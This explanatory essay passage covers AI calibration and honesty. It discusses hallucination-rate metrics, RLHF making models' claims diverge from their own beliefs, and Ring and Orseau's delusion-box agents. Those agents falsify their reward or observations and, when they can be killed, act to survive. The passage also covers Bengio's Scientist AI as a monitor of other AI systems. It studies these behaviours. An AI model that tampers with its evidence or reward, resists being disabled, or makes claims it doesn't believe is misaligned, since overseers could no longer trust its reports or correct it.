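A high rate doesn't prove that a model is badly calibrated either. If Fable 5.2 correctly estimated that each of its 91 answers had an 87 per cent chance of being right, it would be perfectly calibrated and would still get these results. With a penalty of 1 point per mistake, as in the net score, it should give all of those answers. A model that refused every question would have a rate of zero even if it couldn't estimate its own reliability at all. The rate measures a model's tendency to answer when it turns out to be wrong, which depends on its threshold for answering as well as its estimates.

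The hallucination rate would also make a poor reward. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10 per cent in the company's overall index and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5 per cent. If Fable 5.2 correctly answered one of the nine questions it left unanswered, its hallucination rate would rise from 12/21 (57 per cent) to 12/20 (60 per cent), and its index would fall by about 0.04 points despite the gain in accuracy.

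Other organisations use the term "hallucination rate" for different measures. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch announcement gave GPT-6 Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent, which OpenAI changed to 2 per cent later the same day. Artificial Analysis puts the same model's rate at about 50 per cent.

### Whether training changes the estimate or only the report

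A model that expresses certainty may have lost information about how reliable its answers are, or it may still have that information but not express it. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found signs that the information remained in a model trained with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which rewards answers that people are likely to prefer. The model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions had become too extreme, but flattening them all by the same factor largely corrected this. With two options, the adjustment would turn a probability of 89 per cent back into 70. It works only if training has exaggerated the probabilities without mixing up their order.

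The experiments by Damani and colleagues provide similar evidence. When they rewarded a model only for correctness, its reported confidence was the same for right and wrong answers. The probabilities it gave to the words of its answers were far too high overall, because it had usually settled on an answer in its written reasoning before stating it. But they were still higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 72 per cent of the time, slightly better than the confidence reports of the model trained to give them.

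A simple probe on the same model's last layer did much worse. It ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 55 per cent of the time, and its squared error of 0.24 was no better than always reporting the average accuracy. But the last layer's activations also determine the probabilities of the answer's words, so they contained information that a different method could find. Orgad and colleagues reported in 2024 that such probes work best at the exact words of the answer, and that a probe trained on one kind of question often fails on others. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model has no estimate of its own reliability.

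Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, compare a model's beliefs with its claims more directly. They borrow the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech that is indifferent to the truth, and measure indifference as

$$1 - \left|\,\text{correlation between belief and claim}\,\right|$$

For example, a shopping assistant might be 90 per cent sure that one camera is waterproof and 10 per cent sure that another is. If it recommends only the first as waterproof, its claims follow its beliefs and the index is low. The index is also low if the assistant always claims the opposite of what it believes, because its claims still depend on its beliefs. If the assistant is equally likely to call either camera waterproof, the index is close to 1.

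Liang and colleagues tested versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 and found that RLHF increased the index. The models more often made claims that their own estimates didn't support, while those estimates changed much less. We would expect this if customers rate the assistant before they have used the product. Calling a camera waterproof then earns a good rating whatever the assistant believes, so training doesn't reward it for basing its claims on its beliefs.

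The "beliefs" in this study are the probabilities the model states when the researchers ask the same question in multiple-choice form. They could differ from whatever estimate the model uses elsewhere. All three sets of results suggest that training on rewards can make a model's reports differ from information it still has, but none shows that the model always keeps that information. A model may keep an estimate that no longer affects reward because removing it earns no reward, but keeping it accurate earns none either.

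### Agents that can alter their own evidence

All the scoring rules above assume that the system can't influence what it is scored on. An honest model earns $p^2$ under the reward with a confidence term, so if it could choose its own questions, it would earn the most by choosing ones it was sure to get right.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, take this to its limit by giving an agent a *delusion box*, a device between the agent and its surroundings that can replace any observation with one the agent prefers. Their agents are idealised planners with unlimited computing power that start with probabilities over all computable environments and update them on everything they observe. The agents differ only in what they value:

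| What the agent values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|
| Reward signals | Sets the reward signal to its maximum |
| Observations that show a goal achieved | Shows itself those observations |
| Correct predictions of its next observation | Shows itself a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Ruling out possible environments | Avoids relying on the box |

The reward-driven agent may use the box without being certain that it exists. Let $P$ be its probability that there is a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least $P$. Not using it gives at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if the agent would get the maximum reward in every environment without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once $P$ is above $1/(2-\bar r)$, if not earlier. This threshold is 67 per cent if honest work earns half the maximum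 reward, and 91 per cent if it earns nine tenths.

This agent replaces only its reward signal, so it can still observe its surroundings accurately. Ring and Orseau then let the environment alter the agent's program, so that the agent can in effect be killed. Under the conditions they consider, the reward-driven agent now behaves like one that cares only about survival, and it has good reason to watch for threats. The agents that value apparent success or correct predictions are worse off, because they falsify the observations they would need to detect danger. A prediction-seeking agent using the box could be perfectly calibrated about its next observation while knowing nothing about the world outside.

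The agent that values knowledge avoids this because a sequence it wrote itself gives it no information about which environment it is in. Ring and Orseau argue this only for an ideal version that already knows its environment when it plans, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. Wanting to survive doesn't guarantee accurate beliefs either. If an agent becomes convinced that a certain action would disable it, it may never try that action and so never discover that the danger has passed.

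In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard proposes another remedy, which is to define the agent's utility over the state of the world as its model describes it, instead of over its observations. Suppose a robot wants the floor to be dry. If it makes its moisture sensor read "dry", its model records that it tampered with the sensor and that the floor is still wet, so tampering gains it nothing. Hibbard concedes that this requires an accurate model, but replies that an agent without one has simpler problems, such as that it might mistake a pistol for a hair dryer and shoot itself.

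These agents plan explicitly to maximise a quantity, but a neural network trained on rewards doesn't necessarily do so. It repeats whatever earned reward in training. If the network never had a chance to tamper with its observations, it may not tend to do so. If it did have the chance, training would have reinforced the tampering along with everything else that raised its reward.

### A predictor without goals

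In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose avoiding these incentives by building *Scientist AI*, a system that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals in it. One part generates theories that could explain the available data, and another answers questions by averaging over those theories, giving more weight to those the data support.

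One suggested use is to check the actions of other AI systems. Suppose a robot's plan is harmless under a theory with a 90 per cent probability, but has a 50 per cent chance of causing an accident under a theory with a 10 per cent probability. The average risk, weighted by probability, is 5 per cent, so a checker that uses both theories and allows risks of up to 1 per cent would reject the plan, while one that kept only the more probable theory would approve it.

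Bengio and colleagues argue that such a system leaves little room for hidden goals, because the data and the initial probabilities of the theories determine one correct answer to every question. This is true of exact Bayesian calculation, but nobody can do that calculation for the whole world, so a trained network would have to approximate it. Its errors could be largest in unusual situations, as KataGo's are, and that is when people would most need a reliable warning. The argument also doesn't rule out a network learning something like planning because it helps with difficult predictions.

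Predictions can also change what they predict. If a bank's customers believe the system completely, announcing a probability $q$ that the bank will fail could make them withdraw enough money for it to fail with exactly that probability. Every announcement would then be perfectly calibrated, but the expected squared error would be $q(1-q)$, which is 0.25 for an announcement of 50 per cent and about 0.01 for 1 or 99 per cent. Training on such outcomes would therefore favour extreme announcements, and would reward near-certain failure as much as near-certain survival. A system that learns only from data recorded before it made any predictions doesn't have this incentive. Developers could also ask the system to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer, though they could check its accuracy only on answers that nobody had acted on.

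Another objection is that a good predictor is easy to turn into an agent. Anyone could write a short program that uses the predictor to estimate how likely each available action is to achieve a goal, carries out the best one, and repeats. The combined system would have goals even though the predictor has none. Companies that earn more from agents than from forecasts would have a reason to build one.

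A system that never acts has to rely on others for its evidence. It could calculate which experiment would reduce its uncertainty most and leave people to decide whether to run it. If they let the system run experiments itself, it would be close to Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeker, which has no reason to deceive itself or to avoid destructive experiments.
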